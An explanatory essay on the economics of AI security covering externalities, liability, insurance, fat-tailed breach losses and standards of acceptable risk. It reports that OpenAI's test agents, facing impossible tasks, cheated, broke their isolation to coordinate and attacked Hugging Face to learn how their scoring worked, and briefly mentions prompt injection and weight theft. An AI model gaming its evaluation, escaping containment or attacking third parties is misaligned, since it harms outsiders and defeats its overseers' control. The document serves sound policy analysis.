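A developer can also use a model only internally instead of releasing it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that people at both companies are debating whether to do this with their strongest future models. Some of her more than two dozen sources think the companies can work out how to control these models, while others think the companies should stop training new ones.

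Restricting a model to internal use gives up less than not using it at all. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Internal use also prevents some attacks, such as jailbreaks by members of the public, because they have no access to the model.

But someone can still steal the weights, which are worth more the further ahead the model is of public models. An employee can misuse the model, and an agent that reads webpages can still encounter a prompt injection. A model can also do harm without an outside attacker. Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

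Anthropic's spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. The distinction between deployment and authority supports this. A company that keeps a model internal has fewer users, but if its own agents work on its code and research, they may have more authority than any customer's agents. The company still needs to restrict their permissions and monitor them.

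Taking care can also mean delaying training or release. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. The employees who want to stop training are asking for an activity level of zero at an earlier stage. If a company doesn't train a model, there are no weights to steal and no internal agents to go wrong, but the company also loses whatever research the model would have done.

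## Who bears the loss: the firm's best level and society's

When a company decides how widely to use a model or how well to protect it, it thinks first of its own losses. A breach can also harm people who had no part in the decision. In Choi's model, counting their losses lowered the best level of deployment. Counting them also raises the best level of security, so a firm that follows the marginal rule can still spend too little on security.

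### The case for leaving security to the market

In *The Challenges of Machine Learning and Their Economic Implications*, Borrellas and Unceta conclude that security needs no new policy. They argue that buyers reject products they consider insecure, voters reject insecure government systems, and courts make companies pay compensation when an insecure model harms somebody. They also expect companies to pay for research into better defences, because secure products sell and companies therefore gain more from the research than anyone else. In their view, these pressures together lead companies to the level of security that is best for society. For example, no carmaker would routinely launch self-driving cars that it couldn't make robust against attack.

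Borrellas and Unceta make much the same argument about privacy. A company that leaks its training data may lose customers, its lead over competitors and its access to new data, and regulators may fine it. They say these incentives maximise social welfare "in the absence of negative externalities", a condition that their section on security lacks.

How much of the loss the company bears depends on whom a breach harms. If it harms only the company and customers who understand the risk, customers will pay less for a riskier product, so the company bears the cost of their risk as well as its own. Strangers harmed by a breach can't respond by paying less. Borrellas and Unceta end by asking for more research on externalities and monopolies, but they don't revise the conclusion about security.

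### Adding $6 million of harm to outsiders

Suppose a breach still costs the firm in the worked example $2 million, but now also does $6 million of harm to people outside it, who can't make the firm pay. The firm's best level of spending is still $216,000 a year. Society's best level also counts the harm to outsiders, H:

−p′(z)(L + H) = 1

With L + H equal to $8 million, this becomes (1 + z/100,000)² = 40, so z is about $532,000.

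| | Firm's best level | Society's best level |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $216,000 | $532,000 |
| Chance of a breach | 15.8% | 7.9% |
| Firm's expected loss | $316,000 | $158,000 |
| Outsiders' expected loss | $949,000 | $474,000 |
| Total cost to everyone | $1,481,000 | $1,165,000 |

Moving from the firm's best level of risk to society's would cost the firm $158,000 a year, after subtracting what it would save by avoiding breaches. Outsiders would gain $474,000.

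At the social optimum, a breach still happens about once in 13 years. Halving that risk would cost another $632,000 a year but save society as a whole only $316,000 a year. On this curve, the optimal probability of a breach is inversely proportional to the square root of the total harm, so it falls by half when the harm is four times as large and to a tenth when the harm is 100 times as large.

### Buyers who can't see what they are buying

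Customers can punish poor security only if they can recognise it. Suppose two firms sell similar chatbots, and one charges $5 a month more because it spends more on security. Buyers who can't tell the difference in security will choose the cheaper one, and the more careful firm will have to cut its spending or lose its customers.

Borrellas and Unceta describe one case of this problem, in which dishonest companies offer to train a model and then steal the customer's data, and customers can't identify these companies even after using them. Borrellas and Unceta expect honest suppliers to solve the problem by getting certificates from independent testers. That could work, but a certificate is only as reliable as the test behind it, and two tests of the same three OpenAI models ranked them in opposite orders. Borrellas and Unceta also want companies to keep their models' workings secret, even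 during audits, because publishing them would help attackers. This may be wise, but it gives buyers even less information for judging suppliers.

Some people can't respond to poor security by taking their business elsewhere. Credit bureaus such as Equifax collect records on people who never chose to deal with them, and most victims of Equifax's breach were in this position. Borrellas and Unceta admit that customers lose their influence over a company with unusual market power, and that citizens can't refuse a model their government makes them use, but they are discussing explanations and fairness, not security.

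### Harm nobody can trace and firms that can't pay

Their argument also relies on the courts, which usually require victims to prove who harmed them. In their section on interpretability, Borrellas and Unceta explain why this is hard with machine learning. It may be impossible to tell why a model did what it did, its owner may have retrained it since, and it may have run with hardware and software from several companies. Victims who expect to lose don't sue, and companies then cause more harm than they would if they had to pay for it. Borrellas and Unceta therefore recommend that in some cases the company should have to prove that its product was not the cause. This policy is at least as necessary for security as for interpretability, because if a thief uses a card number that five companies held, the cardholder can rarely show which one leaked it.

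Suppose the courts can trace half the harm to outsiders. The firm in the example then expects a breach to cost it $5 million, including its own $2 million loss. It spends $400,000 a year and accepts a 10% chance of a breach, which is much lower than 15.8% but still above the social optimum.

A firm may also be unable to pay for all the harm it causes. If it has only $3 million, it can't lose more than that, so even with perfect courts it will spend $287,000 on security and accept a 12.9% chance of a breach.

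Victims could in principle sue the attacker instead. Dourado's *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?* (2012) quotes the legal scholars Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner, who argue that the law needn't hold anyone else responsible if wrongdoers are easy to identify, can pay for the harm, and can shift responsibility by contract where that makes sense. But hackers are rarely easy to identify, and they often can't pay for the harm.

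### When one firm's weakness endangers another

An airline that screens its own bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, call this the interdependent security problem. Companies that give each other's computers trusted access have the same problem.

Suppose two firms let their agents exchange messages. Each firm has a 20% chance a year of a direct attack that would cost it $2 million, an expected loss of $400,000. Either firm can stop direct attacks for $350,000 a year, but this doesn't stop malicious messages from its partner's agent. An unprotected partner adds a 15% chance of a breach by that route. A firm loses the $2 million at most once a year. Its expected yearly cost, including protection, is as follows.

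| | Partner protected | Partner unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Firm buys protection | $350,000 | $650,000 |
| Firm doesn't | $400,000 | $640,000 |

The firm should buy protection only if its partner has it, because otherwise the breach it pays to prevent may still reach it through the partner. This creates two stable outcomes, in which either both firms buy protection or neither does. Going without protection costs each firm $290,000 a year more than if both had it, but neither can avoid that extra cost by acting alone.

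Kunreuther and Heal show that identical firms face this choice between two outcomes over a wide range of costs and risks. They also find that in some situations the incentive to buy protection approaches zero as the number of unprotected firms grows. In the example, protection is worth $400,000 to a firm with no unprotected partners, $340,000 to a firm with one and about $79,000 to a firm with ten. Brookings' *Interdependent Security Implications for Homeland Security Policy and Other Areas* concludes that governments may have to step in when security has this structure, and gives computer networks as an example.

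The incentives change if protection also stops attacks that come through partners. Lelarge and Bolot (2008), in *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks*, study both kinds of protection in a large network where infections spread between neighbours. Protection that stops only direct attacks becomes more valuable to a firm as others buy it, as in the table. If protection stops all attacks, it becomes less valuable as others buy it, because fewer neighbours are infected, and some firms then free-ride on their neighbours' spending.

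In both cases, firms acting alone fail to reach the social optimum. Lelarge and Bolot also find that fewer firms may buy protection when it works better. If a product stops its users from passing on infections, their neighbours are safer and have less reason to buy it.

### Research that rivals can copy

A company that pays for research on defences, as Anthropic did for its classifiers, receives only part of the benefit if it publishes its method or its rivals work it out. Suppose a new method would halve the price of protection for 100 firms like the one in the worked example. Each firm's yearly cost would fall from $532,000 to $397,000, saving the group $13.5 million a year. If the research cost $1 million, a single firm would need more than seven years to recover the money from its own savings, while the group would recover it in a month.

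The inventor could recover more of the method's value by selling it to the others. Keeping it secret would also stop rivals from using it free, but then 99 firms would go without a cheap defence. A provider whose model many companies use is better placed because it can recover some of its research costs through its prices.

### An externality doesn't prove a market failure

Dourado argues that people who find an externality are too quick to call for regulation. He defines a market failure as a trade that would make somebody better off and nobody worse off, yet doesn't happen. By this definition, harm to outsiders is not enough to show a market failure. If preventing $5 of harm to one person would cost another $10, no trade could improve matters, and the harm should continue.

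When prevention costs less than the harm it prevents, the people affected may arrange it themselves. Dourado's main example comes from the economist Ronald Coase. If a rancher's cattle trample a farmer's crops, and a fence costs less than the crops, somebody will build the fence whether or not the rancher is liable for the damage. A liable rancher will build it to avoid paying damages, and a farmer who can't claim damages will pay for it to save the crops. Similarly, farmers pay beekeepers for pollinating their orchards, as one economist learned by asking them. Economists had thought that beekeepers went unpaid for pollination and needed a subsidy.

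The same could happen in the worked example. If all $6 million of harm would fall on one business partner, that partner would gain $474,000 a year from the extra security, and the firm would need only $158,000 in compensation. They could easily agree on a price between those amounts. But if the harm would fall on 60,000 people, at $100 each, each of them would gain only about $7.90 a year. Few people would negotiate a contract for that, and anyone who refused to contribute would be protected anyway. Bargaining works better between companies that already have contracts than between a company and strangers whose data it holds.

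Dourado also has a reply to this: people find easier ways to cooperate. Security staff at internet providers know each other, and one can ask another to deal with an infected customer quickly. A provider that never helps can expect little help in return. He fears that making providers liable would turn these colleagues into opponents in court. This cooperation depends on a small group of people who deal with each other repeatedly, and a company's customers and its victims are generally not such a group.

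An externality can also be large and still not change the best level of spending. In the earlier example, a firm facing an attacker with costs of $10,000 did best to spend $150,000 a year, which deterred the attacker. That is still the best amount if a breach would also do $6 million of harm to outsiders, because the attacker never comes. Economists call such an externality inframarginal. The same $6 million does matter if an attack costs only $3,000 and the attacker makes one attempt a year. The firm then does best to spend $216,000 and accept the attack, but the best level for society is $733,000, which deters the attacker.

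Firms can even spend too much. Dourado cites a 2000 estimate by Kevin Soo Hoo that another dollar of security spending earned firms less than another dollar spent on other technology. If this estimate counts only the firms' own returns, it doesn't show whether they spent too much from society's point of view. A stronger reason to expect overspending is that part of a firm's loss may be a rival's gain. Suppose half of the firm's $2 million loss comes from customers who move to an equally good competitor, and a breach harms nobody else. Society then loses about $1 million, and the best amount for society to spend falls from $216,000 to $124,000. The contest between two firms to be the less attractive target also led to wasteful spending.

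Dourado claims that the evidence of failure in the market for security is weak, not that the market works perfectly. He wrote before companies gave AI agents access to email and payments, and most of his evidence that firms take security seriously comes from surveys of executives. But he is right that a regulator should be able to name a precaution that firms neglect and that is worth its cost.

### Competition between firms that use the same model

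Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how competition affects spending on safety. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, which in Tsoy's example are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. First the provider decides how much safety training to give the model. Then it bargains with each agency over a fee, each agency decides whether to add its own safety training, and the agencies compete for customers. More training makes accidents rarer, following the same formula as Gordon and Loeb's first family of curves.

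The agencies bear the cost of accidents. Each one brings the total amount of safety training up to

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

unless the provider has already gone further. Here b is the cost of accidents with no extra training, β measures how quickly training reduces that cost, λ is the price of training, and A is the profit an agency loses when its costs rise. A includes sales lost to rivals. Those sales are not lost to the industry, so the amount of training that would maximise the industry's total profit is smaller. Competition therefore leads agencies to spend more on safety than would be best for their combined profit.

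Suppose there are five agencies and β is 1. If their services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), his formulas give 53% more training than the level that maximises the industry's profit, but about 3% less than the best level when customers' gains from the services also count. If the services are very similar (0.8), the agencies do about 9% more training than is best by that second measure. This measure omits direct harm to customers from accidents, so we can't conclude from it that the agencies make their chatbots too safe. In an extension that includes such harm, Tsoy finds that the best level of training can be higher or lower.

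The provider's training helps every agency, but the provider has to share the gains when it bargains over fees. If it keeps half of them, charges by subscription, and has to do four times as much training to be twice as useful to an agency, it does only a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. As long as the agencies add training of their own, they make up the difference and the chatbots end up just as safe. But each agency then pays separately for work that the provider could have done once for all of them.

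Tsoy limits these conclusions to minor, fairly common accidents and excludes catastrophic risks. The model also has no adaptive attackers, and in its basic form nobody outside the market is harmed. It therefore supports Borrellas and Unceta's argument where that argument is strongest, when the people harmed are customers who can leave.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the most prominent recent case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which was not a customer. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit software flaws. It had meant to isolate them from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for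 ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

METR, which evaluates AI models and took no payment for this work, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the activity. The main facts are still clear enough to compare with the argument for leaving security to the market.

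Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI reported no effect on its own customer data, product functionality or service availability, so its customers had little reason to leave. Hugging Face couldn't demand safer tests because it didn't know about them. Coase's question of who could have prevented the harm most cheaply also points to OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Hugging Face could hardly have repaired that vulnerability in advance, whereas OpenAI controlled the experiment.

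California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had misled the public and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It also said it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

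As in the worked example, a break-in alone doesn't show that OpenAI had spent too little. Judging that requires knowing how likely the attack looked beforehand and what it would have cost to prevent. OpenAI has since set up more isolated test environments, restricted internet access further and added monitoring. These measures were probably available before July, but the fact that OpenAI adopted them afterwards doesn't show whether they looked worthwhile then.

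The suit could change what such an incident costs OpenAI. California is seeking court orders, repayment of improperly obtained money, any profits from the alleged violations, and a $2,500 penalty for each violation by each of two defendants. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. But a court might count violations differently, and giving up profits could cost far more.

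### How each remedy changes the firm's decision

Governments can try several ways to close the gap between the private and social optimum. The table applies some of them to the worked example, where a breach costs the firm $2 million and outsiders $6 million.

| Remedy | What the firm spends | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| None | $216,000 | 15.8% |
| Disclosure that raises the firm's own loss to $4 million | $347,000 | 11.2% |
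| Liability, when the firm has only $3 million | $287,000 | 12.9% |
| Liability, when courts trace half the harm | $400,000 | 10% |
| Liability for all the harm | $532,000 | 7.9% |
| Minimum standard at the social optimum | $532,000 | 7.9% |
| Public research that halves the price of protection | $174,000 | 11.2% |

Under full liability, the regulator doesn't need to know the firm's breach probability function, because a firm that pays for all the harm will choose the socially optimal level of risk on its own. Full liability also discourages overuse of a system, as strict liability discourages excessive driving. But victims who expect full compensation may take less care, and liability works only if the firm can be identified and is still solvent after the harm.

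The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This would cover the kind of harm that Hugging Face suffered. The effect on safety investment depends on whether the liability is new. Tsoy shows that if a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the firms that use a model to its provider, the provider raises its fees and nobody invests more in safety. New liability, for harm that nobody pays for now, can increase investment, unless it reduces profits so much that everyone has less reason to invest.

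A minimum standard works even if victims can't trace the harm or the firm can't pay for it, because it applies before anything goes wrong. The regulator needs to know roughly where to set it, but on this curve any required spending between $216,000 and about $1.16 million makes society better off than no standard. Differences between firms are a bigger difficulty. If a breach at another firm would harm no outsiders, forcing it to spend $532,000 would waste $158,000 a year. And if the standard lists approved products instead of results, a firm may buy the products without becoming much safer. Tsoy adds that very strict standards could drive providers out of the market or stop other firms from using AI.

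Insurance can give a firm a reason to spend more on security if the insurer checks that security. Suppose the firm is liable for all the harm and insured for the full $8 million. An insurer whose premium equals the expected loss would charge $1,265,000 a year if the firm spent $216,000 on security, but only $632,000 if it spent $532,000. The firm would save about twice as much on its premium as it spent on the extra protection. If the insurer charged every firm the same premium, the firm would have no financial reason to spend anything on security. Insurance also does little for outsiders if the firm isn't liable to them, since it then covers only the firm's own $2 million loss. Where firms are liable, compulsory insurance can help cover harm that they are too poor to pay for themselves. Lelarge and Bolot also favour insurance for networks, where it could reward a firm for protection that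 mostly benefits its neighbours.

A law that requires firms to report breaches increases a firm's own loss from a breach by damaging its reputation, so that more customers leave. Dourado objects that customers who want to know about breaches can choose a company that promises to tell them, and that others may prefer a cheaper, less secure service. This is reasonable for customers, but outsiders have no contract with the firm that could include such a promise. Voluntary disclosure can also be incomplete. According to Xinhua, California alleges that OpenAI made public only 27 of its more than 80 incidents.

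Public research makes the firm safer while letting it spend less, so firms are unlikely to oppose it. But it doesn't close the gap between the firm's best level and society's, because the firm still ignores the harm to outsiders. When protection costs half as much, the social optimum also moves, to spending of $397,000 and a 5.6% chance of a breach. Research can also make the other remedies work better. Dourado suspects that when firms spend too little on security, it is usually because nobody knows which further precautions are worth buying. Evidence on that question would help firms choose defences, insurers set premiums and regulators decide what to require.

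## Catastrophic losses, unequal burdens and rival standards

Liability, insurance and minimum standards can move a firm towards the level of security with the lowest total cost to everyone. Some critics doubt this is the right target. They argue that the average loss may be impossible to calculate, that a total doesn't show who bears the losses, and that people have good reasons to judge risks by other standards.

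### When the average depends on the worst case

A few huge losses can dominate an average. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) analysed a commercial database of 132,126 events, of which only 3.5% had a recorded loss. For unauthorised collection of personal data, the average loss was $46.8 million and the median was $450,000.

Statisticians often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

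(m/x)^α

where m is the smallest possible loss and α, the tail index, measures how quickly large losses become rare. Suppose a breach costs at least $1 million and α is 0.7. Losses ten times as large are then only about five times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size adds about twice as much to the average as the step before. If nothing limits the size of a loss, the average is infinite. This happens whenever α is 1 or less.

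In practice, losses are limited, if only by the amount of wealth in the world, but the average loss then depends on where the limit is. The table uses the breach curve from the worked example, with no loss exceeding the limit.

| Largest possible loss | Average loss per breach | Best yearly spending | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $16 million | $804,000 | 5.5% |
| $10 billion | $35 million | $1.22 million | 3.8% |
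| $100 billion | $71 million | $1.79 million | 2.6% |
| $1 trillion | $145 million | $2.59 million | 1.9% |

In the last row, fewer than one breach in 100 costs more than $1 billion, but those breaches account for 89% of the average loss. A firm's own history would hardly help it choose between the rows, because the median loss is about $2.7 million in all of them. The best level of spending only triples when the assumed worst case rises a thousandfold, but it keeps rising however large that assumption gets.

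A tail index of 0.7 is realistic. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, estimated it at 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of personal records lost in large incidents. The index was similar across businesses, schools, governments and medical institutions. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, cite estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for financial losses from cyber incidents, close to those for nuclear accidents. Other data sometimes give an index above 1, which implies a finite average.

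With an index of 0.7, the average incident typically becomes about 2.7 times as large when the list of incidents grows tenfold, because a longer list is more likely to include a very large one. Maillart and Sornette point out that the internet can therefore seem more and more dangerous even if the risk has not changed.

*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) studies events that hit several organisations at once. The researchers used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 such events, along with four known catastrophes. The claims don't show each event's full cost, so they used the number of victims as a stand-in. They estimated an index of about 0.74. They extrapolated that an event 100 times as large as the biggest in their data would cost up to $200 billion and happen about once in 206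 years.

They find this reassuring, since two natural disasters in the past 20 years cost more than $200 billion and insurers coped. But the standard deviation of the 206-year estimate is 621 years. Two other curves, both with finite averages, fit the claims data about as well as the Pareto curve, so the data can't show whether the average is finite. The data also date from before AI made attacks much cheaper.

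Chen and Wang warn that familiar methods can fail or even give reversed results when the average is infinite. For example, two firms that insure each other by splitting their losses equally normally each face less risk of a very bad year. But with a tail index of 0.7 and no limit on losses, each firm's half of the combined loss is about 23% more likely to exceed any very large amount than its own loss would have been. Limiting losses in the model makes the average finite, but Chen and Wang note that the results may then depend on the limit or be misleading.

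### Risk aversion and Weitzman's dismal theorem

Risk aversion makes the worst case matter even more. Suppose someone with $10 million has a 1% chance of losing $9 million, an expected loss of $90,000. Economists often model risk aversion by measuring wellbeing as the logarithm of wealth, so that losing half of one's money hurts equally whether one is rich or poor. Under this model, the person would pay up to $228,000 to remove the risk. Someone twice as risk-averse would pay up to $826,000. If the possible loss were the whole $10 million, both would pay almost everything they had to avoid even a one-in-a-billion chance of it, because in these models the harm grows without limit as wealth approaches zero.

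In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman based an argument about climate change on this property. He added that extreme outcomes look more likely once we admit how little we know. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve with a known average, but a forecaster has to estimate its spread from nine observations. The forecaster should put the chance of a result more than six times the estimated spread above the average at about 1 in 10,000, compared with about 1 in a billion if the spread were known for certain. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it as thin as the bell curve's.

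Weitzman combined this fat tail with strong aversion to ruin and proved that having a little more to consume in the future has infinite expected value, so society should give up almost anything now to protect itself. He called this result the dismal theorem. To get a finite answer, an analyst has to limit how bad a catastrophe can be, much as governments set a finite value on preventing a death. The answer then depends heavily on that limit, about which there is little evidence. Weitzman said he didn't know how much extra caution this justified, but he objected to treating small, uncertain probabilities as zero. His short list of possible catastrophes includes "runaway computer systems", though he worried more about the climate.

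His main critic was William Nordhaus, another climate economist. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, points out that a society with these preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision. He also shows that a fat tail is not enough for the theorem. Suppose the probability of ending up with very low consumption c is proportional to c^k, and the harm grows in proportion to c^(1−a), where a measures risk aversion and is more than 1. The expected harm is finite if

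k + 2 > a

It is finite with k = 1.5 and a = 2.5, and infinite with k = 1 and a = 3.5. Nordhaus concluded from historical data on climate and consumption collapses that nobody had yet found a real case that met the theorem's conditions.

He suggests testing a calculation by repeating it with rarer and rarer events included. For example, a building code might require houses to stand 100 metres from a fault line. If the best distance barely changes when planners include the 1,000-year earthquake, they can stop adding rarer events. If it keeps growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, there is no best policy. The firm in the table fails this test unless somebody can put a limit on its losses.

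Nordhaus also observes that the dismal theorem contains no policies. A decision depends on how much each option changes the tail. If no available policy could stop the worst asteroids, they are irrelevant to the choice between policies. The marginal rule likewise requires only the loss that a defence prevents.

Some defences partly solve this problem by creating the missing limit. If the firm in the last row of the table could divide its data and permissions so that no breach cost more than $1 billion, its average loss would fall from $145 million to about $24 million. It would stay near $24 million even if the worst case without the limit were far above $1 trillion. When losses have fat tails, a cap on damage therefore prevents much of the expected loss and makes the rest possible to estimate.

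Economists have also used the rule for the largest risks from AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person. If AI posed that risk over the next 20 years, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be worthwhile. In most of his scenarios, at least 1% of GDP a year is justified, even without counting future generations. The justified amount is finite because Jones puts a finite value on each life. It also depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured.

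### Harm that nobody can undo

An operator can switch a chatbot back on, but nobody can recall leaked medical records or a stolen copy of a model's weights. This gives a firm a reason to wait if it can learn something by waiting.

Suppose an agent would be worth $5 million over its lifetime, including $500,000 in the first year, but its design has a 20% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would cause a $20 million leak. Deploying it now has an expected gain of $5 million minus $4 million, or $1 million. If a year of testing would reveal any flaw, the firm could instead wait and deploy only a sound agent. It would lose the first year's $500,000, so the expected gain from waiting is 80% of $4.5 million, or $3.6 million. Irreversible harm doesn't overturn the rule here, but the firm would miss its best option if it considered only deploying now or never deploying.

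Waiting is less attractive when decision-makers learn nothing from it or when the delay itself causes irreversible harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. They may entrench ineffective rules if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

Even when nobody can give a sensible probability, a firm can still work out a break-even point, as with the email filter. A defence that costs $1 million a year and would prevent a $10 billion loss is worth buying if it reduces the yearly chance of that loss by more than 1 in 10,000. But if estimates of that reduction range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, they fall on both sides of the break-even point, and the firm has to decide how cautious to be on other grounds.

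### Who bears the risk, and whether they agreed

Even with perfect estimates, comparing total benefits with total losses can justify a system that is unfair to some people. Suppose a clinic's chatbot saves each of 100,000 patients $10 worth of time a year, or $1 million altogether. It also creates an expected loss of $3,000 for each of 200 patients with a rare disease, because a leak would make them easy to identify. Those losses total $600,000, so the chatbot passes the rule's test. But those 200 patients are each $2,990 worse off on average, without having been asked, so that everyone else can save a little time.

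The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that a gain to one person doesn't automatically justify a risk to another. He starts from a right not to have others impose risks on us. If that right were absolute, nobody could drive a car, so he allows exposing a person to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can pass this test because most people both create the danger and benefit from travel, but the chatbot fails it for the 200 patients.

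In *Pricing the Priceless* (2002), the economist Frank Ackerman and the lawyer Lisa Heinzerling also criticise the practice of valuing lives by the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. A worker who takes such a job has at least made a choice, unlike somebody harmed by pollution. They add that analysts tend to ignore existing inequality and leave out whatever they can't price. Medical privacy is hard to price because the cost of credit monitoring doesn't include the harm to a patient whose employer learns of a diagnosis.

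In the clinic, asking for consent would also improve the total. If the 200 patients could opt out, they would give up $2,000 worth of saved time and avoid $600,000 of expected losses. A clinic following the rule would therefore ask for consent if it included that among the options. But consent sometimes costs more, and an unconscious patient in an emergency department can't give it. The clinic could instead compensate the 200 patients, or give their losses extra weight. If it counted each dollar they lose as two, the chatbot would fail the rule. The rule works with any such weight, but it doesn't determine which one is fair.

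An average can hide the same problem in a product's performance. AI Village's *The Spherical Cow of ML Security* describes a detector that catches 99.995% of all malware but only 99.0% of ransomware, so it misses ransomware 200 times as often as its average suggests. The post recommends contracts that state the promised error rate, how to measure it and how quickly the vendor must fix a model that falls short. Customers would then know what risk they were accepting, though people outside the contract would still have no say in it.

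The legal scholar Cass Sunstein answers critics who would avoid such calculations by arguing, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), that every choice carries risks, including the choice to do nothing. If the clinic bans the chatbot, nurses will answer messages when they could be treating patients. Any choice places some value on privacy, and people can dispute that value more easily if someone has written it down.

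This answers the complaint about prices better than the one about fairness. Every standard trades one harm against another, but it can weigh a dollar of loss differently depending on who bears it. Sunstein accepts that officials should consider who gains and who loses as well as the total.

### One hospital and five other standards

Courts and regulators had standards for acceptable risk long before AI agents existed. To compare them, suppose a hospital wants an agent to answer patients' messages, which requires access to their records. The agent would save $2 million of staff time a year. A breach would do $20 million of harm, mostly to patients. Staff answer the messages now, and criminals sometimes trick them into revealing passwords. All the figures are invented. Each protection adds to the ones above it.

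| Option | Extra yearly cost | Yearly chance of a breach | Expected harm | Harm avoided by this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present system, no agent | | 7% | $1,400,000 | |
| Agent with a basic filter | | 6% | $1,200,000 | |
| Agent can open only the sender's record | $300,000 | 2% | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| A person approves every reply | $500,000 | 1% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Separate, isolated computers | $1,500,000 | 0.2% | $40,000 | $160,000 |

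Each standard leads the hospital to a different decision.

| Standard | What it requires | Result for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the old system | Be at least as safe as what the new system replaces | The basic filter is enough |
| Hand formula | Take a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents | Limit access to records |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents | Also have a person approve replies |
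| Fixed ceiling of 0.5% a year | Stay below the ceiling whatever it costs | Also buy isolated computers |
| Strong precaution | Don't proceed until someone shows that the system is safe | No agent |

A comparative standard requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. European railway engineers use a version of it. The standard is easy to explain, and it avoids holding a new technology to a level of safety that people never met. But it lets the hospital ignore a $300,000 precaution that would prevent $800,000 of harm. It can also mislead if the two systems fail differently. An employee who falls for a trick may expose a few hundred records, while an agent with wide access could expose all of them.

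**The Hand formula.** In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L (B < PL). If the precaution reduces the probability of an accident without eliminating it, B should be compared with the reduction in PL. This is the marginal rule with the victims' losses included.

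A court considers each precaution separately, which can change the result. Human approval costs $500,000 and prevents only $200,000 of harm, so it is not worth buying, even though approval and limited access seem worthwhile as a pair because together they cost $800,000 and prevent $1 million of harm.

British safety law often requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained the phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after a mine roadway collapsed and killed a man. An employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. No statute defines "grossly". Britain's Health and Safety Executive once suggested a ratio of cost to benefit of up to 3 for risks to workers, and from 2 to 10 for risks to the public, depending on how high the risk is.

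In the hospital, human approval costs 2.5 times the harm it prevents, and isolated computers cost 9.4 times. At a ratio of 3, the hospital must adopt approval but not the computers; at 2 it need adopt neither, and at 10 it must adopt both. The usual argument for the extra weight is that estimates of harm are uncertain and that the person at risk is not the one saving the money. Society spends more than the marginal rule recommends, accepting some waste in exchange for protection against these problems.

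The Health and Safety Executive also sets a ceiling on risk. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable in almost all circumstances. A ceiling protects each person from being sacrificed for a greater overall benefit, which is close to what Hansson wants. But the hospital's ceiling of 0.5% makes it spend $1.5 million to prevent $160,000 of harm, which values each dollar of harm to patients at more than $9. Once the risk is below 0.5%, the ceiling gives the hospital no reason to reduce it further, even if the next precaution is nearly free. The hospital would also need about 600 years without a breach to confirm from its own records, with 95% confidence, that its yearly chance of a breach was under 0.5%.

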